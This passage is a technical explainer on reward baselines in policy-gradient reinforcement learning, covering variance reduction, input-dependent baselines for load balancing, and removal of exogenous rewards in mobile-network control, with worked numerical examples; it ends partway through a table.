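# Reward baselines: separating an AI agent's own performance from shared background trends in training

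## What a baseline does

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that later rewards are higher. But the reward seldom measures only what the agent did. When traffic to a group of servers surges, an agent that assigns jobs to them scores lower whatever it does, and a trading agent can make money in a rising market even if it picks stocks badly. A baseline is a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before adjusting the agent, to remove as much as possible of what the agent did not cause.

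### From reward to update

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$ in state $s$ (the situation as the agent observes it). The return, $R$, is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Training aims to raise the expected return, whose gradient is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises it fastest.

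Computing that direction exactly would take the result of every action in every state. Policy gradient methods estimate it from the agent's own trials instead, raising the probability of actions that high reward followed. The classic recipe is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out for networks of randomly firing units. After each trial the algorithm moves the parameters a small step along

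$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s).$$

The factor after $R$ is the score, the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. A large positive return moves the parameters far in that direction, a small one moves them a little, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. A single step may be badly wrong, but the average step over many trials points along the true gradient.

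Now split the return into its sources:

$$R = f(s,a) + c + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the effect of the action, $\varepsilon$ is noise specific to one trial, and $c$ is a common factor outside the agent's control that changes the reward equally for every action. Only $f$ contains information about which action was better, but the update multiplies the score by the whole sum, so a large $c$ makes up most of the update.

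With a baseline $b$ the update becomes

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s).$$

The difference $R-b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the action turned out. The baseline $b$ is usually the expected return from the state, $V(s)$. In practice, a second network, called a critic or value function, learns to predict this return.

### Why the subtraction is harmless, and when it isn't

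Subtracting something from the reward sounds like tampering with the goal. Williams allowed it on one condition: given the parameters and the input, the baseline must be statistically independent of the action under judgement. The proof takes two lines. The average contribution of the baseline to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\, b\, \nabla\log\pi(a|s) = b\sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s)$$

$$= b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

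The first line uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, and the second uses the fact that probabilities sum to one. Raising one action's probability lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount, so the effects of a baseline that is the same for every action cancel on average. The baseline therefore adds no bias (systematic error) to the estimated gradient. It can change only the variance, the random scatter of the estimate around its average.

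The argument still holds if $b$ varies with the state, the hour or the weather. $b$ may even depend on inputs that arrive after the action, such as the jobs that later reach a server, as long as the action did not influence them.

The proof fails at the step that moves $b$ outside the sum if the baseline has a different value $b(a)$ for each action. The baseline then has to stay inside, which leaves $\sum_a b(a)\nabla\pi(a|s)$, the gradient of the baseline's expected value. In general this term is not zero, so the algorithm optimizes a different objective unless the update is corrected. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) show the correction, which adds the missing gradient back to the update as a separate term and makes an action-dependent baseline unbiased again.

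### A good day and a bad day

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which earns 1, and action B, which earns 0. The reward also shifts by +10 or −10 each day, with equal probability, whichever action the agent takes. The policy has a single parameter, a logit (a number that a fixed S-shaped curve turns into the probability of A), and it currently picks each action half the time. For this kind of policy, the score is 1 minus the probability of A when the agent picks A, and minus the probability of A when it picks B, so here the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The true gradient is 0.25, in the direction of A.

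Four equally likely things can happen. The table gives the update for each, under three choices of baseline.

| Action and day | Reward | No baseline | Constant baseline 0.5 | Baseline 0.5 plus the day's ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good day | 11 | +5.50 | +5.25 | +0.25 |
| A, bad day | −9 | −4.50 | −4.75 | +0.25 |
| B, good day | 10 | −5.00 | −4.75 | +0.25 |
| B, bad day | −10 | +5.00 | +5.25 | +0.25 |
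| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | | 25.06 | 25.00 | 0 |

All three columns average to the true gradient, as the proof shows. But the constant baseline, which equals the mean reward, removes almost none of the variance. On half the trials, the update still pushes the policy away from the better action, and that push is about twenty times the size of the true gradient. To reduce the standard error of the estimated gradient to a tenth of the gradient's size, an algorithm would have to average about 40,100 trials with no baseline, about 40,000 with the constant baseline, and only one with a baseline that accounts for the day.

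A constant baseline removes the average level of the reward but leaves the common factor in. Williams describes a popular alternative, a running average of past rewards. It would do no better here, because each day's coin flip is independent of the previous ones, but it would help if good days came in long runs.

Tucker and colleagues give the general form of this result. They split the variance of the estimated gradient into three parts: one from visiting only some of the possible states, one from trying a single action in each, and one from seeing a single course of events afterwards. The baseline affects only the second part. In the example, if the state does not include the day, the variance of 25 belongs to the third part, and no baseline computed from the state can reduce it. If the state does include the day, the same 25 moves to the second part, where a baseline can cancel it. The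 policy doesn't need to see the day as long as the baseline does, so choosing a baseline mostly means choosing what information to give it.

Tucker and colleagues also used this accounting to examine action-dependent baselines that included the correction term, for which several groups had reported gains. On standard simulated control tasks, learned versions of these baselines did not reduce variance below that of an ordinary state-dependent baseline. They then read the published code for three of the methods. In each, the implementation departed from the unbiased formula in the paper, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, and their tests showed that these departures were crucial to the reported success.

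### The baseline with the least variance

In the table the mean reward is also the best possible constant. That is a coincidence of the even split between A and B. For the general case, write $S$ for the score. The average update does not depend on $b$, so minimising the variance amounts to minimising the expected value of $(R-b)^2\|S\|^2$. This is a quadratic in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

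$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\|S\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|S\|^2\right]}.$$

The formula is an average of returns, with each trial weighted by the squared length of its score. Trials with long scores move the parameters furthest, so a mismatch between baseline and return in those trials adds the most variance to the gradient estimate.

Suppose the policy now picks A nine times in ten. The mean reward has risen to 0.9, but the optimal constant has fallen to 0.1. The optimal constant weights each reward by the squared score, and the score is 0.1 when the agent picks A and −0.9 when it picks B. Each choice of B, which earns 0, therefore counts 81 times as much as a choice of A. The mean reward is a worse baseline here than none.

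The result took two decades to reach its general form. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the average-reward baseline to Sutton, who proposed it in 1984 based on intuition and experiments. In 1990, Dayan found the optimal baseline for two actions, which is the sum of their expected rewards, each weighted by the probability of the other action. Williams proved that baselines add no bias but conceded that his analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another. Weaver and Tao then showed that, in long-running tasks where the algorithm discounts future rewards (gives less weight to later ones), the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as discounting approaches zero. In their three-state test system, the best constant went from about 0.6 of the average under heavy discounting to very near the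 average under light discounting.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the optimal constant baseline and the optimal state-dependent baseline for any fixed level of discounting. They also showed that a constant baseline $b$ that differs from the optimum $b^*$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. For the policy that picks A nine times in ten, using the mean of 0.9 instead of the optimum of 0.1 adds 0.06 to a variance of 9.00, all of which comes from the day. Perfecting the constant is not worth the effort while a common factor of that size is still in the reward.

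### Why practice settles for the expected return

Most algorithms subtract the expected return instead of using the optimal formula. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls this "a heuristic with seemingly little formal justification", but it has some justification. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, writes the optimal constant as the mean reward plus a correction for the correlation between reward and squared score length. If the two are uncorrelated, the correction is zero and the mean is optimal, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out. Greensmith and colleagues similarly conclude that the expected return is a good choice when the two are nearly independent.

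The other reason is that the weights take extra computation. They require the length of each sample's gradient, whereas training code normally computes only the gradient of a whole batch. In a language model, each action is a token (a word or a piece of one), and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact weights would take a separate backward pass through the network for every token. The total for an answer is also unknown until the model has finished writing it. The benefit also looked small for a long time. Williams, reviewing Dayan's simulations, saw a slight gain in speed and thought a more convincing advantage had yet to appear.

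That judgement may be out of date for language models. Their answers run to thousands of tokens, and gradient lengths differ widely between answers, so the correction should matter most there. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) computes a gradient-weighted baseline in a single backward pass, where the naive version needs two. Li and colleagues replace the gradient lengths with a stand-in computed from the model's output probabilities, which adds almost no computation. The stand-in is close to zero for tokens the model was nearly certain to produce. They report that training with 4 sampled answers per question then matched the performance of 32 and cut token use by more than 65%. The common alternative, the mean reward of several answers to the same question, takes even less computation and needs no critic.

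A critic also has a second use, which is easy to confuse with its role as a baseline. Besides subtracting the critic's prediction for the current state, an algorithm can cut the return short after a few steps and use the critic's prediction in place of the remaining rewards. As Tucker and colleagues explain, the two uses differ in bias. Subtracting the prediction from the full return adds no bias, however inaccurate the critic is. Replacing later rewards with a prediction also lowers the variance, but it biases the gradient unless the critic is exactly right, which no trained critic is.

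Baselines also help in ways that lower variance does not explain. If there are no good or bad days, and A always gives a reward of 2 and B always gives 1, an agent with no baseline becomes more likely to repeat every action it takes, including B. An unlucky run of Bs therefore makes further Bs more likely, and Williams showed that such a learner has some chance of settling on B permanently. With any baseline between 1 and 2, every update makes A more likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found more generally, in *Beyond variance reduction*, that the noise of the gradient estimates and the curvature of the objective are not enough to predict how such learners behave.

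*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The variance is unbounded in this method with or without a baseline, but subtracting the expected return lets the method converge to the best policy. According to the analysis, the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. The proof covers one family of algorithms, but it is a reason not to judge a baseline by its effect on variance alone.

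### Three operations that look alike

Training code often subtracts one number from the reward and divides the result by another in a single line. How this affects what the agent learns depends on where the two numbers come from.

Subtracting a term that does not depend on the action leaves the goal unchanged. The noise falls if the term follows the common factor, but it can also rise. In the good-day example, a constant baseline of 20 would raise the variance from 25 to about 120. The average update would still be 0.25, and an agent with enough trials would still learn to pick A.

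Multiplying rewards by different numbers in different tasks changes how much each task counts, whereas subtracting an action-independent baseline does not. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the size of the steps. Suppose one network handles two tasks, and some change to its parameters would raise the reward on task X by 1 and lower the reward on task Y by 0.5. Training on the sum favours the change. Dividing task X's rewards by 10, perhaps because they are spread ten times as widely, shrinks the gain to 0.1, so training then opposes the change. This may be a sensible correction for arbitrary units, or it may give too little weight to the task that mattered.

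Subtracting something the agent influences changes the goal. In the earlier example, where action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, suppose we subtract 2 whenever the agent picks A and nothing when it picks B. The average update changes from +0.25 to −0.25, and the policy learns to pick B. Subtracting each action's own expected reward, 1 for A and 0 for B, looks more reasonable but is nearly as bad, because the average update is zero and the agent learns nothing. In both cases the algorithm maximises the reward minus the subtracted term. A designer may change the goal deliberately, for instance to penalise an agent for damage it does along the way, but doing so by accident is dangerous.

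Baselines are easy to misuse by accident in tasks with many steps, because each state depends partly on earlier actions. An algorithm can safely subtract $V(s)$ when evaluating an action taken in $s$, because that action can't affect which state the agent was already in. But subtracting the same $V(s)$ from the reward itself gives every earlier action that led to $s$ a penalty that grows with $V(s)$. An agent trained that way has an incentive to steer towards states with low expectations, much as a manager whose pay depends on beating her peers has an incentive to make them do worse.

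## Load balancing across servers

A load balancer decides which of several servers handles each arriving job. Its results depend heavily on the number and size of later jobs, which it doesn't control. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues used this problem in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) to introduce a baseline that accounts for those later arrivals. The algorithms they tested are now old, but research published in 2026 still builds on the idea.

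### A burst of large jobs

In the simplest version, two servers work at the same speed, and each has its own queue. Jobs arrive at random times, and most are small but a few are enormous. When a job arrives, the agent observes the two queue lengths and picks a server. Its reward is minus the number of jobs in the system, multiplied by the time since its last decision. Each job therefore lowers the return by one for every unit of time until it is finished, so the policy with the highest return also has the shortest average completion time. The best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue.

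Mao and colleagues trained an agent on this task with A2C, a standard policy gradient method that uses a critic as its baseline, and the agent struggled to learn even that rule. Suppose the agent correctly picks the shorter queue and a burst of huge jobs follows. Both queues grow, the return falls far below the critic's prediction, and the update makes the correct choice less likely. If the agent picks the longer queue just before a quiet spell, the update makes that mistake more likely.

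Training the critic for longer would not help, because it receives only the queue lengths. These can be identical before a burst and before a lull, so the best the critic can do is predict the average over both.

### Giving the baseline the future

Mao and colleagues call an environment input-driven if an outside process, such as job arrivals, network bandwidth or wind, affects its states and rewards. The process must be exogenous, meaning that it evolves independently of what the agent does. Their input-dependent baseline has the form

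$$b(\omega_t, z_{t:\infty}),$$

where $\omega_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$ and $z_{t:\infty}$ is the whole sequence of inputs from then on. In practice they use the expected return given both. The advantage then compares the agent's return with what its policy would earn on average from the same queues and under the same burst. They also derive the version with the least variance, which again weights returns by squared score length, but they use the simpler one.

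The baseline can use future arrivals because the algorithm computes its updates after the episode has ended, when the arrivals have already been recorded. The trained policy doesn't use the baseline, so it needs no forecast of arrivals.

Nor does it bias the gradient, because the arrivals are independent of the action, given what the agent observed:

$$\Pr(z_{t:\infty}, a_t \mid \omega_t) = \Pr(z_{t:\infty} \mid \omega_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid \omega_t).$$

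This holds because sending a job to server 1 doesn't change which jobs arrive next, and the policy chooses before it can see those jobs, so they can't have influenced the choice.

A toy example in the same paper allows an exact calculation. A walker steps forward or back, $a_t = \pm 1$, while a random shove $z_t$ also moves it by one unit either way, and the reward is $a_t + z_t$. At the start of training the walker picks each direction half the time. With later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, conditioning the baseline on the shoves lowers the variance of the gradient estimate by

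$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{4(1-\gamma^2)^2}.$$

A similar calculation gives a remaining variance of $\gamma^2/4(1-\gamma^2)^2$, so the baseline divides the variance by $1 + \mathrm{Var}(z)/\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it roughly halves the variance if the shoves have size one, and divides it by about 103 if they have size ten. The remaining variance comes from the randomness of the walker's own later steps, which this baseline does not include.

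### Learning a baseline for each sequence

The input sequence $z_{t:\infty}$ is difficult to handle because it can be very long. In the larger load-balancing task, an episode contains 500 jobs. An LSTM, a type of neural network that reads sequences, is the natural choice, but it gave no significant improvement over the ordinary critic in the two environments where Mao and colleagues report trying one. The two methods that worked both replay the same input sequence several times.

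The first method generates a fixed set of arrival sequences, ten in the experiments, and trains a separate critic for each, while a single policy learns from all of them. In each round, the algorithm picks a sequence at random and runs the policy on it several times (each run is a rollout). It updates the policy using that sequence's critic, then trains the critic on the new returns. The critic doesn't need the arrivals as input, because every return it learns from came from the same arrivals. The drawback is that the policy trains on only ten sequences, and a task that needs thousands would need thousands of critics.

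The second method uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to a new case from a few examples. A single meta-critic serves an unlimited supply of sequences:

1. Generate a new input sequence and run the policy on it $k$ times.
2. Copy the meta-critic and train the copy for a few steps on the first half of the rollouts.
3. Use the adapted copy to compute baselines for the second half.
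4. Start again from the original meta-critic, with the halves swapped.
5. Update the policy with all $k$ rollouts, then adjust the meta-critic so that its adapted copies better predict the returns they were not trained on.

The split into halves ensures that no rollout is used to compute its own baseline. Otherwise, the baseline would depend on the actions it is used to evaluate. If the critic had memorised a rollout, its prediction would cancel that rollout's return completely, and the agent would learn nothing from that rollout.

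### What the experiments found

In the two-server example, the input-dependent baseline reduced gradient variance by a factor of 50 and raised test reward by 33% compared with the ordinary critic. Only the agent trained with the input-dependent baseline performed nearly as well as the shortest-queue rule.

Mao and colleagues then tested two tasks with no known formula for the best policy. One had ten servers of very different speeds, where reserving some for small jobs can help. In the other, a video player chose among seven quality levels for each segment of a video as mobile network bandwidth varied. With the ordinary critic, A2C did worse than the traditional hand-written rule on both tasks. Input-dependent baselines raised its test reward by 25–33%, enough to beat the rule, and the meta-learned version did best. The 100 test episodes used input sequences that were not in the training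 data, so memorising the training sequences can't explain the gains.

The simulated locomotion tasks were a two-legged walker in random wind, a running "half-cheetah" on floating tiles and a robot arm following a moving target. With TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, the improvement ranged from 25% to threefold. With PPO, a later method in the same family, it ranged from 42% to 3.5-fold. When the researchers hid the wind from the walker, it performed slightly worse, but the baseline still helped.

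These numbers come from tasks where outside inputs matter a great deal. Mao and colleagues added random inputs to standard robotics benchmarks, making the tasks much harder, and left out Atari games because those have no such inputs. A baseline can produce gains this large when the common factor is large, but there is no reason to expect them elsewhere.

Gains in production look much smaller. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system for Facebook's web video platform whose training included a variance reduction method. Over a week and more than 30 million viewing sessions, the system beat the existing, carefully tuned algorithm by at least 1.6% in video quality and 0.4% in stalling. It had several other new components, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from variance reduction.

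### Getting more from a recording

Both ways of learning the baseline require recording the inputs and replaying them. This is easy in a simulator and possible for some physical systems, for instance by applying recorded forces to a robot again. The operator of a live service can't make customers send the same requests again. Mao and colleagues left the problem of unrepeatable inputs for future work.

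Much of the later research still needs recordings but also assumes that the effect of each decision is known. A cloud operator knows exactly what happens when a virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer) goes onto a particular server, and only the future requests are unknown. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues point out in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) that the operator can therefore replay a recorded sequence of requests to score any policy, including one that has never run.

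Their method, hindsight learning, gives the complete recording to an optimisation program called a hindsight planner, which computes the best total reward that could have followed each possible action. The policy then trains on those values. In one experiment, they compared hindsight learning with the input-dependent baseline, using real requests to Microsoft's cloud and 80 simulated physical machines. They measured both against Best Fit, a widely used rule that picks the machine with the least capacity left over.

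| Method | Average machines saved relative to Best Fit |
|---|---|
| PPO | −0.50 |
| Policy gradient with input-dependent baseline | −0.057 |
| Hindsight learning, two versions | 3.71 and 4.33 |
| Upper bound with full knowledge of requests | 4.96 |

With the input-dependent baseline, the agent only matched Best Fit, while hindsight learning came close to the upper bound. However, hindsight learning had the advantage of using the system's exact rules and an optimisation solver. On five real clusters, where the planner was only approximate, its gain over Best Fit shrank to between 0.1% and 0.7%.

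The drawback is bias, because the planner can also use the recording for every later decision and so overstates what a policy without foresight could earn. Sinclair and colleagues show that the resulting loss stays small in several resource problems, but prove that in others it grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

Their paper's example of choosing between two sailing routes also shows a weakness of the input-dependent baseline. Route 1 takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, while route 2 takes 1 and 51. The east wind blows 49% of the time, so route 2 is far better on average, at 26.5 against 74.5. A policy that picks each route half the time has an average duration of 50.5 in either wind, so making the baseline depend on the wind gives the same baseline and removes no variance. The wind is exogenous, but it changes which route is better without changing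 this average. Even a perfect input-dependent baseline removes only the part of an input's effect that is common to all the actions. It works well for a burst of jobs, which lengthens the wait whichever server the agent picks.

Comparing actions under identical inputs can increase the variance of the comparison. With the average durations above, the difference between one trip on each route has a variance of about 1,250 if the winds are independent and about 2,500 if the trips share the same wind. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) examines this issue for agents built on language models, where several attempts at a task can share the same random events. It gives a condition under which sharing reduces variance and a counterexample in which it does not.

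Work from 2026 mostly strengthens the case for replay when the rules are known. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that an agent in such a system doesn't need to explore and can always take the action that currently looks best, because each recording provides information about every policy. If either the reward rule or the way actions change the system is unknown, the guarantee no longer holds and losses can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, also assume that the agent knows how its actions change the controllable part of the system. The main term of their bound on the agent's losses then depends on the number of exogenous states, and the numbers of controllable states and actions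 affect it only logarithmically.

In inventory management, ordering policies already commonly learn by replaying stored histories through a simulator. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) builds on policies trained this way. The simulator is differentiable, so the algorithm can compute how a small change in each order affects the total cost. It doesn't have to infer this effect from the returns of random trials, and it needs no baseline.

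None of this works without a record of the inputs. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to extract useful information from everything that happened after an action, and use that information in the baseline. Because later events include consequences of the action, the researchers constrain the extracted information to contain nothing about what the agent did. Training therefore has to enforce an independence from the agent's actions that recorded inputs already have, and bias can return wherever the enforcement falls short. The method also requires carefully designed training objectives and, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes, makes the architecture more complex.

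*Look Back* (2026) avoids a learned critic by comparing several samples with the same input. If the input sequence is available, the average of those samples directly estimates the baseline of Mao and colleagues. The method can remove the exogenous part of the return without identifying it first.

### Arrivals that react to the agent

A more serious limit is that this method assumes the agent's actions don't affect arrivals. Suppose the reward is revenue and customers leave after slow service. An agent that sends too many jobs to one server drives customers away, so fewer jobs arrive for the rest of the day. A baseline conditioned on those arrivals predicts low revenue, so the advantage excludes the loss the agent caused, just as it would exclude a loss from bad luck. Because the baseline now depends on the agent's actions, a better critic would only remove the loss more completely.

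Most later work assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the inputs. Maran and colleagues treat the flow of water into a reservoir as exogenous, though they acknowledge that evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which the controller can affect. This assumption holds if the reservoir's walls are roughly vertical and evaporation is small. Sinclair and colleagues say that cloud requests are independent of the operator's decisions to a first approximation, and they leave to future research the settings where actions have a limited effect on the inputs.

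A recording can have the same problem even if the agent in training never affects anyone. In video streaming, for example, the measured download speed can depend on the size of the file the player chose, so the record partly reflects the algorithm that was running at the time. *CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) corrects for this by learning a causal model that separates the underlying network conditions from the effects of the algorithm's choices. On real and synthetic data, including more than ten months of records from a video service, its simulation errors were on average 53% lower than those of an expert-designed simulator and 61% lower than those of one trained by ordinary supervised learning. The recovered network conditions could be replayed as an exogenous input. But the causal model learns from a randomised trial of several algorithms, and a company with logs from only one algorithm doesn't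 have that data.

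## Mobile networks and customer demand

A mobile network operator can adjust many settings from hour to hour, including the signal threshold that determines when a phone may switch to another frequency band with a stronger signal. Suppose an agent controls this threshold and loses reward for every user with low bandwidth. Most of that loss depends on how many customers are online, where they are and how the weather affects the radio channels. A traffic accident that puts hundreds of people on their phones lowers the hour's reward whatever threshold the agent chose.

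*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) deals with swings in customer demand by removing their effect from the reward. Its algorithm has to work out from the data which parts of the state are exogenous, whereas the load-balancing methods started with a record of the outside inputs. The agents used Q-learning, which learns to predict the future reward of each action in each state and favours the actions with the highest predictions. Q-learning has no separate baseline, so swings in demand directly affect its predictions, and it has to learn in very small steps to average them out. The neural networks in these experiments had one or two layers of 20 to 40 units, tiny even for 2018, but the theory does not depend on their size.

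### Splitting the state and the reward

Dietterich and colleagues divide the state into an exogenous part $x$, such as demand, and an endogenous part $e$, which the agent can affect. With a prime marking the next time step, $x$ is exogenous if

$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,x,a).$$

The first factor contains neither the action nor $e$, so nothing the agent does can reach $x$, even indirectly. Influence may run the other way, since demand can change the part of the network that the agent controls. The reward splits into a sum:

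$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e,x,a).$$

The central result is that any policy that is best for $r_{\text{end}}$ alone is also best for the full reward. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. With one step left, the best action has the highest $r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e,x,a)$, and the first term is the same for every action. With more steps left, the best action also depends on the value of the next state, which by the previous step of the proof is $V_{\text{exo}}(x') + V_{\text{end}}(e',x')$. The action can't change the probabilities of $x'$, so the expected value of $V_{\text{exo}}(x')$ is also the same for every action, and only the endogenous terms affect the choice.

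Earlier actions do not affect $x$, so the algorithm can safely subtract $r_{\text{exo}}(x)$ from the reward itself at every step, which it could not do with $V(s)$. It can subtract any function of $x$, because the expected total of that function is the same under every policy. A poor estimate of $r_{\text{exo}}$ therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, and the only drawback is extra noise.

The additive split is also less restrictive than it looks, because $r_{\text{end}}$ can depend on $x$. If the best threshold at rush hour differs from the best one at night, that difference belongs in $r_{\text{end}}$. Any common factor that multiplies the effect of the action also belongs there, and subtraction can't remove it.

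For the same reason, the policy still needs demand as an input after the algorithm has removed it from the reward. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, warn that filtering out the exogenous process can lead to worse decisions, because a policy that ignores it need not be optimal. This is correct for policies that do not observe $x$. They cite the 2018 paper as an example, but every agent in its experiments observed the whole state, and only the reward changed.

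### When removal adds noise

Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always make learning easier. Let $B_x$ be the exogenous part of the return and $B_e$ the endogenous part. The variance of the full return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) + \mathrm{Var}(B_e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e),$$

and removal leaves only $\mathrm{Var}(B_e)$. The variance therefore falls if and only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e).$$

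If the exogenous and endogenous returns are independent, their covariance is zero, and removing the exogenous part always helps as long as it varies. Removal helps more if the covariance is positive, but it can hurt if the two parts tend to offset each other. For example, a busy hour in a mobile network might lower the exogenous return but raise the endogenous return, because a good threshold has more congestion to relieve.

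Suppose the exogenous return $B_x$ has variance 4, the endogenous return $B_e$ has variance 5, and their covariance is −3. The full return then has variance $4 + 5 - 6 = 3$. Removing the exogenous part raises the variance to 5, because that part was cancelling some of the noise in the endogenous return. Dietterich and colleagues convert variance into a number of trials with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average falls far from its true value. By this bound, 240 trials with the full reward are enough to estimate a policy's value to within 0.5, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, compared with 400 trials without the exogenous part.

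The condition compares removing all of $r_{\text{exo}}$ with removing none of it, but the algorithm could also remove a fraction. Any function of $x$ is safe to subtract, including a quarter of $r_{\text{exo}}$, which lowers the variance to 2.75 in this example. The best fraction is $1 + \mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e)/\mathrm{Var}(B_x)$, which can be above one or, if the offsetting is strong enough, below zero.

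The condition strictly applies to evaluating one fixed policy by averaging many trials. Dietterich and colleagues argue that this is closely related to the difficulty of training a critic or estimating a policy gradient. They also derive formulas for computing the variance and covariance step by step for any state, but these require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't have.

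### Finding the exogenous part in the data

The network controller observed five features: the number of active users, the average number registered, an index of channel quality, and two measures of the share of traffic made up of small data packets. Nobody had marked any of them as exogenous. A single feature can also depend partly on demand and partly on the agent.

Both of the paper's discovery algorithms use a database of past transitions to look for exogenous weighted sums of features. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A set of weighted sums counts as exogenous if, once its current values are known, neither the action nor the rest of the state helps to predict its next values. Testing for every kind of dependence is hard, so the algorithms measure only the linear correlation that remains after accounting for the current values. They accept a set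 if this measure, the partial correlation coefficient, is below a threshold, which was 0.05 in the main experiments.

The global algorithm first treats all $d$ dimensions of the state as exogenous and finds the weights that give the smallest remaining correlation. If that correlation is above the threshold, it repeats the search with one fewer dimension until a set passes. In the worst case it solves $d$ difficult optimisation problems.

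The stepwise algorithm replaces these with a series of smaller problems:

1. Among the directions not yet tried, find the one whose next value is least correlated with the action, given its own current value and the exogenous directions found so far.
2. Test that direction again, this time against both the action and the rest of the state.
3. Keep it if it passes, and continue until there are no directions left.

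The search in step 1 leaves out the endogenous state because the algorithm hasn't identified it yet, and step 2 catches variables that depend on the action only through that state. The search also assumes that each new variable depends only on itself and on those found earlier, which is false when several exogenous variables drive one another. Dietterich and colleagues could not say mathematically how badly this could affect the results, but they tested it on a five-dimensional system with three exogenous variables that all influenced each other and found no apparent difference between the two algorithms.

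After either search, a linear regression predicts the reward from the exogenous variables. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the reward, and the agent trains on the remainder.

### What the experiments found

For the mobile network, the researchers had five days of hourly data from 105 cells. They built a simulator by stitching together segments of these records, and measured each policy by its improvement over the manufacturer's recommended configuration. The reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. With either discovery algorithm, Q-learning converged in 165 steps. By then, Q-learning on the full reward had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps, or 54% more, to achieve the rest.

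Both approaches reached the same result, as the theory predicts, since the reduced problem has the same best policies. The benefit was faster learning. The evidence is still modest, because the agents never controlled a live network and five days contain few unusual events.

A two-dimensional test violated the covariance condition by design. The exogenous reward was highest when its variable was near −3, the endogenous reward was highest when its variable was near +3, and the exogenous variable pushed the endogenous one slightly in its own direction. The exogenous return had a variance of 0.235, below the 0.388 needed for removing the exogenous reward to help. As predicted, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward. But agents that used the discovered split between exogenous and endogenous reward matched the full-reward agent.

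Dietterich and colleagues attribute this surprise to extra exogenous state that the algorithms found and the researchers hadn't known about. The regression may also have helped. In the data used to fit it, a linear regression's residuals are uncorrelated with its predictions, so subtracting those predictions avoids removing too much from a single step's reward, whereas subtracting the true exogenous reward can remove too much.

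On a system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, both discovery algorithms performed substantially better than training on the full reward. The global algorithm learned fastest, faster even than an agent given the true endogenous reward. Both algorithms matched that agent on a small route-planning task in which traffic affected the reward. They nearly matched it on the five-dimensional system, where learning from the full reward was very slow.

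Except for the mobile network, these problems were synthetic, and their exogenous variables followed the linear rules that the algorithms assume. In the two-dimensional and 30-dimensional tests, the agents would also have needed much more training to find the best policy, so those results show faster early learning but not what happens by the end of training.

### Subtracting the agent's own effect

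The proof requires $x$ to be exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues describe the number of active users as driven by factors outside the policy's control, which is reasonable for a whole network. But if the count covers a single frequency band, the threshold can move users out of that band, so the count depends partly on the agent's actions.

In a hypothetical example, three threshold settings face the same demand. Setting A relieves congestion by moving 80 users to another band, while setting B improves service slightly without changing the number of active users. The regression, fitted mostly on swings in demand, predicts that the reward rises by one point for every 10 fewer active users.

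| Setting | Users with low bandwidth | True reward relative to C | Active users relative to C | Subtracted as demand | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | +6 | −80 | +8 | −2 |
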